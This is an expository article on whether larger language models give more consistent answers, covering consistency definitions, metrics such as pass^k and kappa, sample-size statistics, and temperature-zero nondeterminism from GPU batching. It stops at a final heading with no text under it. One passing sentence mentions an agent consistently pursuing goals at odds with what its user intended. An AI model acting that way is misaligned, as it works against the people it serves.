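# Does scaling language models make their outputs more consistent, or only better on average?

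## What does consistency mean for a language model, and how does it differ from average quality?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, so it can answer a question by producing the answer one fragment at a time. It usually picks those fragments partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A small change of wording can also change the answer. A model is consistent to the extent that its answers stay the same despite this randomness and small changes of wording. Most published test scores measure average quality, which is a separate property. Suppose two models each take a test of 100 tasks many times, and both average 50%. The consistent model solves the same 50 tasks on every run and fails the rest, while the inconsistent model solves any given task about half the time.

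Users can learn fairly quickly which tasks the steady model handles and do the rest themselves. With the erratic model, they have to check every task. If checking is easy, though, the erratic model is more useful, because five independent tries at a task give a 31 in 32 chance of at least one success, while the steady model will fail the tasks it can't do however often the user retries.

An auditor worries about whether a model treats identical cases the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that gets the same refund request five times, approving it three times and denying it twice, although the policy and the facts are the same each time. An agent is a model that works through a task in a series of actions, using tools such as a booking database. If the requests had come from five customers,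 two of them would have a complaint and perhaps a legal claim, whatever the agent's average success rate.

A safety evaluator cares most about rare, severe failures. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs on some prompt, a single test run has a 99% chance of missing it, and a hundred runs still have a 37% chance. If the model did it every time, the first run would reveal it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the catastrophic harm caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. They add that the stakes depend on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable running on its own.

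A model that is always right is also always consistent, so inconsistency might be a temporary problem. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but note that models are far from it on realistic agent tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. That seems right, but accuracy and consistency still can't vary independently when accuracy is close to perfect.

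### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software then samples, meaning it picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An early pick therefore affects everything after it. If the first word of an answer is "Yes", the rest will probably support it.

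Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 0.1 raises the more likely token to 0.98. At temperature zero, the software by convention always picks the most likely token.

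In principle, a model at temperature zero should always give the same output for the same prompt, but in practice it may not. Computers round numbers, and a busy server may add them in a different order from one run to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, the resulting rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and the text diverges from there. Rabanser and colleagues ran their agents at temperature zero where they could and attribute the remaining variation to causes like these. The exceptions were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering and had no temperature setting they could adjust.

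Developers do not generally test at a temperature of zero. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. For problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, the team drew 64 answers to each question and reported the average accuracy. That average leaves out how steady the model is on each problem, which the 64 answers would show very well.

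A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The largest Qwen3 model, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Whether it is bigger than an ordinary model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters depends on whether one counts total or active parameters.

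The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, including the question, any documents and the earlier conversation. Context length is the amount it actually receives. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) reports a window of one million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, enough to hold all of *Moby Dick*. Most questions fill very little of a window that large.

### What has to stay the same, and under what change

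*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some authors do not define it, and some of the definitions contradict one another. Specifying what is supposed to stay the same clears up much of the confusion.

The strictest form of consistency is producing the same text, word for word. Few people need that. More often they want the same answer, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as agreement. A weaker requirement is that the answers be equally correct. If the right date is 1905 and a model gives 1912 on one run and 1915 on the next, its answers differ but both are wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so its measure would count those two wrong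 dates as agreement. A study that compared the dates themselves would find the model less consistent.

Agents can also vary in the steps they take. A coding agent asked to add input checks to a login form may edit the visible page first on one run and write the tests first on another, and both runs may succeed. Rabanser and colleagues measure separately whether an agent uses the same types of action across runs and whether it takes them in the same order. They also track cost, because an agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request is hard to budget for even if both runs succeed.

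A model is logically consistent if its answers to different questions don't contradict each other. For example, a model that affirms a statement should deny its negation. A model can fail at this even if it answers each question the same way every time.

A definition of consistency must also specify which changes should leave the result the same. The simplest test runs an identical prompt again, and repeat consistency is how often the model gives the same answer or outcome. Prompt sensitivity is how much answers or scores change when a tester alters the prompt without changing its meaning. The tester can reword the prompt ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription") or change its format, for example by numbering multiple-choice options instead of lettering them. If the prompt includes solved examples, the tester can replace or reorder them. The tester can also add text around the question,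 but that text may contain information that should change the answer.

These tests are easy to confuse. If someone rewords a question and runs it at a temperature well above zero, a different answer could come from the new wording or from random sampling. Faghih and colleagues address this by always taking the likeliest token, which leaves wording as the most likely cause. They also had people compare about 1,250 of their machine-written paraphrases with the original questions. Agreement that the meaning was exactly the same was 92–98%, depending on the dataset, so a few of the apparent inconsistencies may be reasonable answers to slightly different questions.

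One of their results is a real case close to the 50% example. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 52.3% on the original wording of TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and 52.7% when they took the most common grade across all the wordings of each question. The most common grade differed from the grade on the original wording for 16.5% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled, so comparing the two averages hides most of the effect of wording. The disagreement rate, the share of questions on which a set of runs or paraphrases yields at least two different graded answers, was 31%.

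Consistency is not good in itself. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time is perfectly consistent but wrong. In the same study, the smallest Qwen3 model was steadily inaccurate on SimpleQA, a harder factual test, scoring 0.0% both on the original questions and on average across the paraphrases. Beyond factual questions, Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals at odds with what its user intended.

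In some uses, people want variety. A brainstorming tool that returns the same ten ideas every time would score high on consistency and be nearly useless, and creative writing is similar. In these cases a user can raise the temperature. Novikova and colleagues suggest that inconsistent answers may also prompt people to check what they read. This might be true in a classroom, but it only works if the reader sees more than one answer, and most people ask once.

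### Three comparisons that all pass for "scaling"

The ideal test of whether scale makes models more consistent would change only their size. The closest alternative is to compare sizes within one model family, and Pythia is probably the best controlled. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order and for the same number of tokens. They built the family because no existing set of models met their requirements for this kind of research.

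Even Pythia is not perfectly controlled. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves the one-billion-parameter model out of comparisons across sizes, partly because it was trained with a different number format and partly because it has fewer layers than the next smaller model. These flaws are minor. The larger limitation is that Pythia models are small by current standards and were trained only to predict text, whereas the models people use have also been trained to follow instructions.

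After that further training, the models in a family can no longer be compared cleanly. All the Qwen3 models first learned from the same set of about 36 trillion tokens, but their later training differed. The models with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters went through four more stages of training, on reasoning and then on general requests. The models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, along with one mixture-of-experts model, instead learned from the larger ones by distillation. In this method, which *Gemma 2* (2024) describes for a family of Google models, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a large model assigns to every possible next token, instead of learning from the token that actually came next in a text.

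This matters for consistency because the spread of those probabilities produces variation between runs. A distilled model may inherit some of its teacher's consistency or inconsistency, whatever its own size. The Qwen Team reports that in preliminary experiments distillation raised both the success rate on a single attempt and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. A difference between the 14-billion and 32-billion models could therefore reflect size or training method, and comparing the two models is not enough to tell which. The two smallest Qwen3 models also have a context window a quarter as long as the others'.

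People also use "scaling" to describe the change from one model generation to the next, but many things besides size can change between generations. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the training text doubled, the number of languages went from 29 to 119, and the models gained a reasoning mode. A newer model also need not be larger to perform as well. Before any instruction training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model performed about as well as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has more recent training data than Gemini 1.5 Pro and reasons before it answers, but its context window is half as long. Finding that a newer model is more consistent than its predecessor helps people choose between them, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size.

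The remaining comparison is between the price tiers of one developer, such as Google's cheaper Flash and more expensive Pro. The sizes of these models are mostly secret, so price is an uncertain guide to size. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, including its size. Tiers can also differ in training. The Gemini Team says it used distillation for the 2.5 models of "Flash size and below", and in the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, Google described both Flash and Flash-Lite as non-thinking models. Rabanser and colleagues write about larger and smaller models, but they compare tiers and generations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so their results don't isolate the effect of parameter count.

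Scale could plausibly make a language model more consistent or less, which is part of why people dispute its effect. A more capable model should put more probability on the right answer, and so give it more often. But it may also have more ways of wording a reply or doing a task, so its runs could differ more. The evidence is hard to compare because studies differ in whether they repeat identical prompts or reword them, whether they compare grades, text or actions, and whether "larger" means more parameters or a higher price. Accuracy also usually rises with scale, and a model that gets nearly everything right has few questions left on which its answers can vary, so a gain in consistency may only reflect the gain in accuracy.

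## How is consistency measured, and why does it change when accuracy does?

Most measures of consistency start from each task's success rate $p$, the chance that a single run gets the task right. A tester estimates $p$ by running the task several times and taking the share of successes. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of that score between runs is $p(1-p)$. This is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time.

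### Measures built on the success rate

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, use the same pair of ideas under the names "correctness potential" and "consistent correctness". Outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, instead rescales the variance so that it runs from 0 to 1. With $T$ tasks, and a bar for the average over tasks, it is

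$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2 = 1-4\,\overline{p(1-p)}.$$

Here are the steady and erratic 50% models from the previous section, with $k=5$:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average run variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pass@5 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Pass^5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the disagreement rate, the chance that $k$ runs include both a success and a failure. It is 0 for the steady model and 0.94 for the erratic one. The rate grows with the number of runs. A model with a 90% success rate on a task will produce mixed results 18% of the time in two runs, 41% in five and 65% in ten, so disagreement rates from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

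Pass^k has a different drawback because it mixes consistency with accuracy. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 0.59 and ranks above the steady 50% model, even though its outcome consistency is only 0.64. That ranking is right for someone who needs five successes in a row, but it doesn't show which model is steadier.

Estimating these quantities takes some care. Putting the observed success rate straight into $p^k$ gives too high an answer on average, because a lucky set of runs raises $p^k$ by more than an unlucky set lowers it. For a task with a true success rate of one half, five runs would give an average estimate of 0.11 for pass^5 when the truth is 0.03. With $n$ runs and $c$ successes, the unbiased estimates count how many of the possible groups of $k$ runs contain a success, or contain nothing else:

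$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Rabanser and colleagues use other formulas for an agent's actions and resource use. They compare how often each type of action occurs in two runs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. For the order of actions, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's sequence into the other's, and divide by the length of the longer one. Both scores are 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of runs. For resources, they divide the standard deviation of each resource's use by its mean, average these ratios and raise $e$ to the negative of that average, so an average ratio of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61. Their headline consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources,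 so it can rise while outcomes become less consistent.

### Accuracy moves the score by itself

Suppose increasingly large models attempt one hard task, and their success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.95. Outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 before rising to 0.81, even though only the models' ability to do the task has changed. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would report that scale makes models less consistent, and one who tested only the larger models would report the opposite.

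The same thing happens over a whole benchmark. If overall accuracy is $P$, the average run variance can't exceed $P(1-P)$, and it reaches that maximum when every task has the same success rate. Outcome consistency therefore can't fall below $(2P-1)^2$. The lowest possible score is 0.81 at either 95% or 5% accuracy. At 50% accuracy, any score from 0 to 1 is possible.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, and explain that outcome consistency divides by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy. But their formula divides by 0.25, which is the largest possible variance only when accuracy is 50%. So I would not call the score independent of accuracy in this form, since it depends heavily on accuracy near 0% and 100%. Rabanser and colleagues also thank four readers for finding a mistake in the calculation as stated in an earlier preprint, so outcome-consistency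 figures quoted from that version may be unreliable.

They did look for one sign of this confound. Results should vary most on tasks of medium difficulty, so consistency should dip at the middle level of GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark with three difficulty levels. Instead, it usually rose or fell steadily from one level to the next. This is weaker evidence against the confound than it sounds, because a dip appears only if a model's success rate passes through 50% between the easy and hard levels.

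A model's accuracy gives a baseline for how consistent it should be. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, mostly on tests of mathematics and code, and found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta$(P, 1-P)$ distribution, where $P$ is the model's accuracy. In this distribution, most questions have success rates near 0 or 1. The average run variance is then $P(1-P)/2$, half the maximum at that accuracy, and outcome consistency is $1-2P(1-P)$, which is 0.50 at 50% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and about 0.90 at 95%. A large model with 95% accuracy and a consistency of 0.90 is therefore about as consistent as expected from its accuracy.

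### Correcting for chance

Studies of agreement between people have the same problem. Two doctors who each call 95% of patients healthy will agree on about 90% of patients even if they assign the labels at random. Fleiss' kappa is a statistic that corrects for this chance agreement.

For right-or-wrong outcomes, two runs of the same task agree with probability $1-2\,\overline{p(1-p)}$. Two runs of randomly chosen tasks agree with probability $1-2P(1-P)$, which is the chance level. Kappa is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most there could be:

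$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{P(1-P)}.$$

If the average run variance is 0.04, outcome consistency is 0.84 at any accuracy. At 50% accuracy, kappa is also 0.84, because the model reliably succeeds on some tasks and reliably fails on others. At 95% accuracy, kappa is only 0.16, because the model rarely fails and knowing the task does little to predict when it will. Under Wang's distribution, kappa is 0.5 at every accuracy, so 0.5 is a natural reference value.

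Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks. For right-or-wrong scores with many runs, it equals kappa. They ran agents 64 times on each question. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o got 6.6% right and GPT-5 got 44.2%, both with web search. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.63, but their figures imply that outcome consistency fell from about 0.83 to 0.62.

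The same runs can therefore support opposite conclusions about consistency, depending on the measure. GPT-4o has high outcome consistency mostly because it almost always fails. Outcome consistency is still the right measure for predicting whether the next run will come out like the last one, and by that measure GPT-5 is harder to predict than GPT-4o. Kappa is better for testing whether a model has become steadier than its accuracy alone would make it.

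The two measures sometimes agree. On FRAMES, where a model must find and combine facts from several documents, GPT-5 with search scored 77% and GPT-4o with search scored 64%. Since 77% is further from 50%, the confound would push GPT-5's outcome consistency up. Instead, outcome consistency fell from about 0.75 with GPT-4o to 0.64 with GPT-5, and the intraclass correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.50. This looks like a real loss of consistency, though it rests on 50 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues also counted any run over 120 seconds as wrong, which could make a slower model look inconsistent if it sometimes ran out of time.

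Kappa depends on the mix of questions, so adding some very easy and very hard ones will raise it even if the model answers the original questions exactly as before. It is also unstable near 100% accuracy, where it is the ratio of two tiny numbers, and undefined at exactly 100%. The underlying problem is a shortage of data. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on nearly solved benchmarks, has the same problem and leaves out combinations of model and question template with too few observed failures for a reliable estimate.

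Kappa also doesn't correct for temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, success rates above one half become 1 and those below it become 0. Accuracy stays at 50%, but kappa and outcome consistency both rise from a third to 1, because answers that used to vary are now always right or always wrong. The effect is less uniform in practice. Honarvar and colleagues tested 22 models on programming problems and found that temperature 0 improved consistent correctness in some of the models, with little effect on accuracy. A comparison between model sizes therefore needs to use the same temperature throughout, or at least report the temperatures used.

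Other measures include error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's total error due to variance, and the POSIX index of prompt sensitivity, which is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to replies.

### Too few runs make a model look steadier

A tester never sees the true success rate, only an estimate $\hat p$ from $K$ runs. Squaring the estimate adds some of its random error to the result:

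$$E\big[(2\hat p-1)^2\big] = (2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

If a model gets a task right half the time, its true outcome consistency is 0, but estimates from five runs average 0.2. This is because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and sometimes all five have the same outcome. With 64 runs, the average overestimate is less than 0.02.

The remedy is to divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when estimating the variance, as Miller does for the variance within a question. The corrected score is

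$$\hat C = 1-\frac{4K}{K-1}\,\overline{\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

A reader can apply this correction to a published average without the raw data. With five runs, the distance from 1 grows by a quarter, so an uncorrected 0.80 becomes 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs and don't apply the correction. Omitting it can't change the order of their models, since it is the same for all of them, but it does make the models look too consistent in comparisons with a study that used more runs.

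The intraclass correlation can also be too high when each question is run only a few times. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found a value of 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with all 64. Their formula treats the spread of the question averages as the difference between questions, but with two runs, much of that spread is due to chance.

### How many questions, runs and paraphrases are enough?

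Running one question 64 times says a lot about that question and nothing about how the model would do on another one. The easiest GAIA level has 53 questions, so 64 runs each gives 3,392 answers, of which GPT-4o got 22.7% right. If those were independent data points, the 95% margin of error would be 1.4 percentage points. The interval Mustahsan and colleagues report, based on question averages, is about 8.7 points either way. (Oddly, the general formula they recommend earlier in the paper is the one that treats every run as independent.)

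Miller's paper set out the statistics for this in November 2024, when most developers published benchmark scores without error bars. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{K}\right).$$

Running each question more times shrinks only the second term. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes an application of this rule, in which the maintainers use a pilot of 100 questions with ten runs each to work out how many runs are worthwhile.

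Questions can also depend on each other. MGSM, a mathematics test, consists of 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in French. In Miller's analysis of real results, accounting for this dependence nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM and tripled it on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Paraphrases are related in the same way as translations, so 12,000 questions in eleven wordings each amount to at most 12,000 independent items.

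A comparison of two models is more precise when both answer the same questions and the analysis uses the difference on each one, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap in accuracy must reach 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores this pairing and uses one run per question. Pairing and averaging over many runs together reduce that to 2–4 points. Averaging helps a lot because, Wang finds, random variation between runs usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, an evaluation needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, even assuming no variation between runs.

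These figures are for accuracy, and consistency is harder to pin down. For a rough idea, suppose two models both score near 50%, with success rates that follow Wang's distribution, and that their consistency scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 in outcome consistency, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need approximately:

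| Runs per question | Questions | Total runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,300 | 8,600 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 20 | 560 | 11,200 |

A gap of 0.10 requires a quarter as many questions. At 90% accuracy, the five-run figure for a gap of 0.05 drops to about 650. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, so these numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Under these assumptions, four or five runs per question is the most efficient choice for measuring consistency. For measuring accuracy on a fixed budget, it is better to add questions and run each one once. But a single run per question gives no information about consistency, and two runs give very little.

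By the same calculation, the 165 GAIA tasks that Rabanser and colleagues ran five times each are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.14 between two models. Their other benchmark, the customer-service test τ-bench, has only 26 tasks after they removed those with known errors, so the gap there would have to be about 0.35. I would not read much into small differences between neighbouring models on τ-bench.

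When the two models differ in accuracy, the tester should compare kappa as well. The simplest way to estimate the margin of error for the difference in kappa is to resample the questions at random many times, keeping all the runs of a question together, and measure how much the difference varies. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest aiming for a standard error of 0.03 or less on the intraclass correlation. They found that the correlation stabilized after 8–16 runs on the easier GAIA levels and about 32 on the hardest, but a stable value can still be imprecise when it comes from 26 questions.

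Other papers recommend anything from three runs to fifty, largely because they want to know different things:

- *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refuses harmful requests. One run matched the majority result of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95%. Three runs may be enough to find out what a model usually does, but that isn't the same as finding out how often it does something else.
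- *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the failure rate of each prompt and finds that extra runs add little after about 20–50.
- *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends no fixed number. The tester continues until the estimate is precise enough or the money runs out.

The same algebra applies to paraphrases as to runs, with the number of paraphrases in place of $K$. About five per question is reasonable if there are many hundreds of questions. To separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs, a tester can run each paraphrase several times, or measure how much more the answers vary across five paraphrases than across five runs of the original wording. The paraphrases also need to resemble what users would write. If they don't, adding more from the same paraphrasing model won't fix the problem.

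Rabanser and colleagues collect five runs and five paraphrases of each task, but their prompt robustness score is the accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original, capped at 1. If rewording turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the score is still 1. The cap also hides chance gains in accuracy on the paraphrases but not chance losses, so a model unaffected by wording will score slightly below 1 on average.

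### Are better prompts also steadier?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report what they call a scaling law of prompt stability, in which prompts that get better answers on average also get more stable ones. Despite the name, the size of the model doesn't vary. They took 12,000 instructions, including coding, creative writing and mathematics tasks, and had one model rewrite each ten times. Some rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, while others changed the style, added irrelevant background, made the instruction vaguer or inserted typos. Qwen-plus, a model from Alibaba, answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third model graded the answers from 1 to 100.

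For each instruction, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the eleven scores. The best-fitting line was

$$\text{mean} = 93.60-1.083\times\text{standard deviation},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.70, so the line accounts for 70% of the differences in mean score.

The accuracy confound could also explain much of this pattern. The line gives a mean score of about 94 out of 100 for an instruction whose scores don't vary, which leaves far more room for scores to fall than to rise. One rewrite that gets a bad answer therefore lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If every score is 94 minus some shortfall, and the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution (many small values and few large ones), the slope would be about −1, because the mean of an exponential distribution equals its standard deviation. The observed slope is −1.083. This doesn't prove that the scores arose in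 that way, but it shows that a similar pattern can occur without any special link between good prompts and stable ones.

The standard deviation also reflects more than the effect of wording. It includes ordinary run-to-run variation, because each prompt got a single answer, and the grader was told to score even subtle differences differently. A vague rewrite may also deserve a different answer. Running the original wording eleven times would have been a good check. If those scores fell on the same line, the finding would have little to do with rewording.

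A second experiment suggests that the confound doesn't account for all of the extra stability. Xie and colleagues built a tool that rewrites prompts with more technical terms and more explicit instructions, and tried it on six kinds of task. In code writing, the mean grade rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. Based on the first experiment, a gain of that size in the mean should lower the standard deviation by about 3.9 points, but it fell by 5.2. For logic puzzles, the predicted fall was 4.4 and the actual fall was 4.6. So in these cases, better answers alone would explain most of the extra stability, assuming the standard deviations in the two experiments are comparable.

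In creative writing, by contrast, the mean fell from 78.9 to 72.6, which should have made the scores more variable, but the standard deviation fell by more than half, from 9.1 to 4.3. Health questions showed the same pattern with a smaller drop in the mean. In both cases, the tighter prompts made the scores steadier in a way that accuracy can't explain, probably by leaving the model fewer ways to answer. The paper considers this a good trade for medical advice, where predictability matters. It seems like a poor one for creative writing, since the stories became more alike in quality mainly by losing the best ones, if the paper's explanation is right.

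## Do larger models give the same answer more often when the prompt is identical?

Repeating a prompt at temperature zero removes random sampling, but rounding differences on a busy server can still change the reply. This makes it hard to compare the consistency of small and large models fairly.

### Why replies differ at temperature zero

A language model calculates the probability of each token by adding up long lists of numbers. The computer rounds after every addition, so the total depends on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which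 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its graphics processors (GPUs) divide the work differently depending on the number of requests in the batch, regardless of their content. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, two parts of the GPU each add one pair, which gives $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch holds four requests, there is enough work to give each part whole requests, and it adds each request's numbers one after another, which gives $((a+b)+c)+d$.

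Most of these rounding differences have no effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the rest. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When they ran the same prompt in a different set-up, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 chat requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent the same requests again with batching, fixing the length of each reply at 512 tokens. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, the rest of the text diverged almost immediately.

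Since one flipped token is enough, longer replies are less likely to repeat exactly. If each token has a probability $q$ of flipping, independently of the others, the chance that a reply of $n$ tokens differs from the previous one is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

At a flip rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, replies of 500 tokens differ about 5% of the time and replies of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. The test by Gond and colleagues suggests the rate can be nearer 1 in 1,000, which would raise these figures to 39% and almost 100%. The formula is only a rough guide, because flips are much more likely at some points in a text than at others.

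Reasoning models write far more than ordinary ones, so they should give the same output less often when the prompt is identical. Yuan and colleagues ran models of both kinds, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero in 12 set-ups that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. On 30 AIME problems, accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 1.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 9.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the reasoning model's text differed between set-ups for over 90% of the problems. That share fell to 2.2% when they used a 32-bit format, which rounds much more finely.

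### Making replies repeatable

In September 2025, Horace He and others at the AI lab Thinking Machines published "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" on the lab's research blog, *Connectionism*. Rounding was already a commonly suspected cause of differing replies. Their main point was that replies vary because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies.

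The lab rewrote the GPU programs that do the additions so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Such programs are called batch-invariant. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, adopted them. In tests of 50 runs each on Qwen3-8B, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The same technique can make replies repeatable above temperature zero if the user also fixes the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws.

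Fixing the order of addition slows the model down, because no single order is efficient for every batch size. LMSYS puts the slowdown at 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and 34% on average for its own. Gond and colleagues found that with 11 requests in a batch, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second even when only one request needed a repeatable reply. Zhao and colleagues measured speed losses of up to 74%.

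Faster methods now exist. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to the same size while the model is writing, so that the ordinary fast programs always add numbers in the same order. This handles 15–324% more text per second than the batch-invariant approach. Gond and colleagues let the server write at full speed, then recheck recent tokens in a fixed-shape batch and rewrite from the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no rewriting.

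Different hardware can produce different outputs even when the batch size is fixed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, got identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU for the layers that do most of the arithmetic, but only by fixing the order of every addition in those layers. They also found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight no longer used identical prompts. This made outputs differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts, when they would otherwise have matched on all of them.

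*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, reports that some models accept a temperature setting of zero but don't apply it. Differences between repeated runs of those models therefore reflect their default sampling as well as any rounding differences.

Deterministic software also doesn't increase a model's confidence in its answer. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model picks the same one every time, but a trivial change to the prompt could still change which one it picks. With deterministic software, every model, whatever its size, would give the same answer each time to an identical prompt at temperature zero. When larger models vary more at temperature zero, it may therefore be because they produce longer outputs or run on busier servers.

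### Larger models do not repeat their text more often

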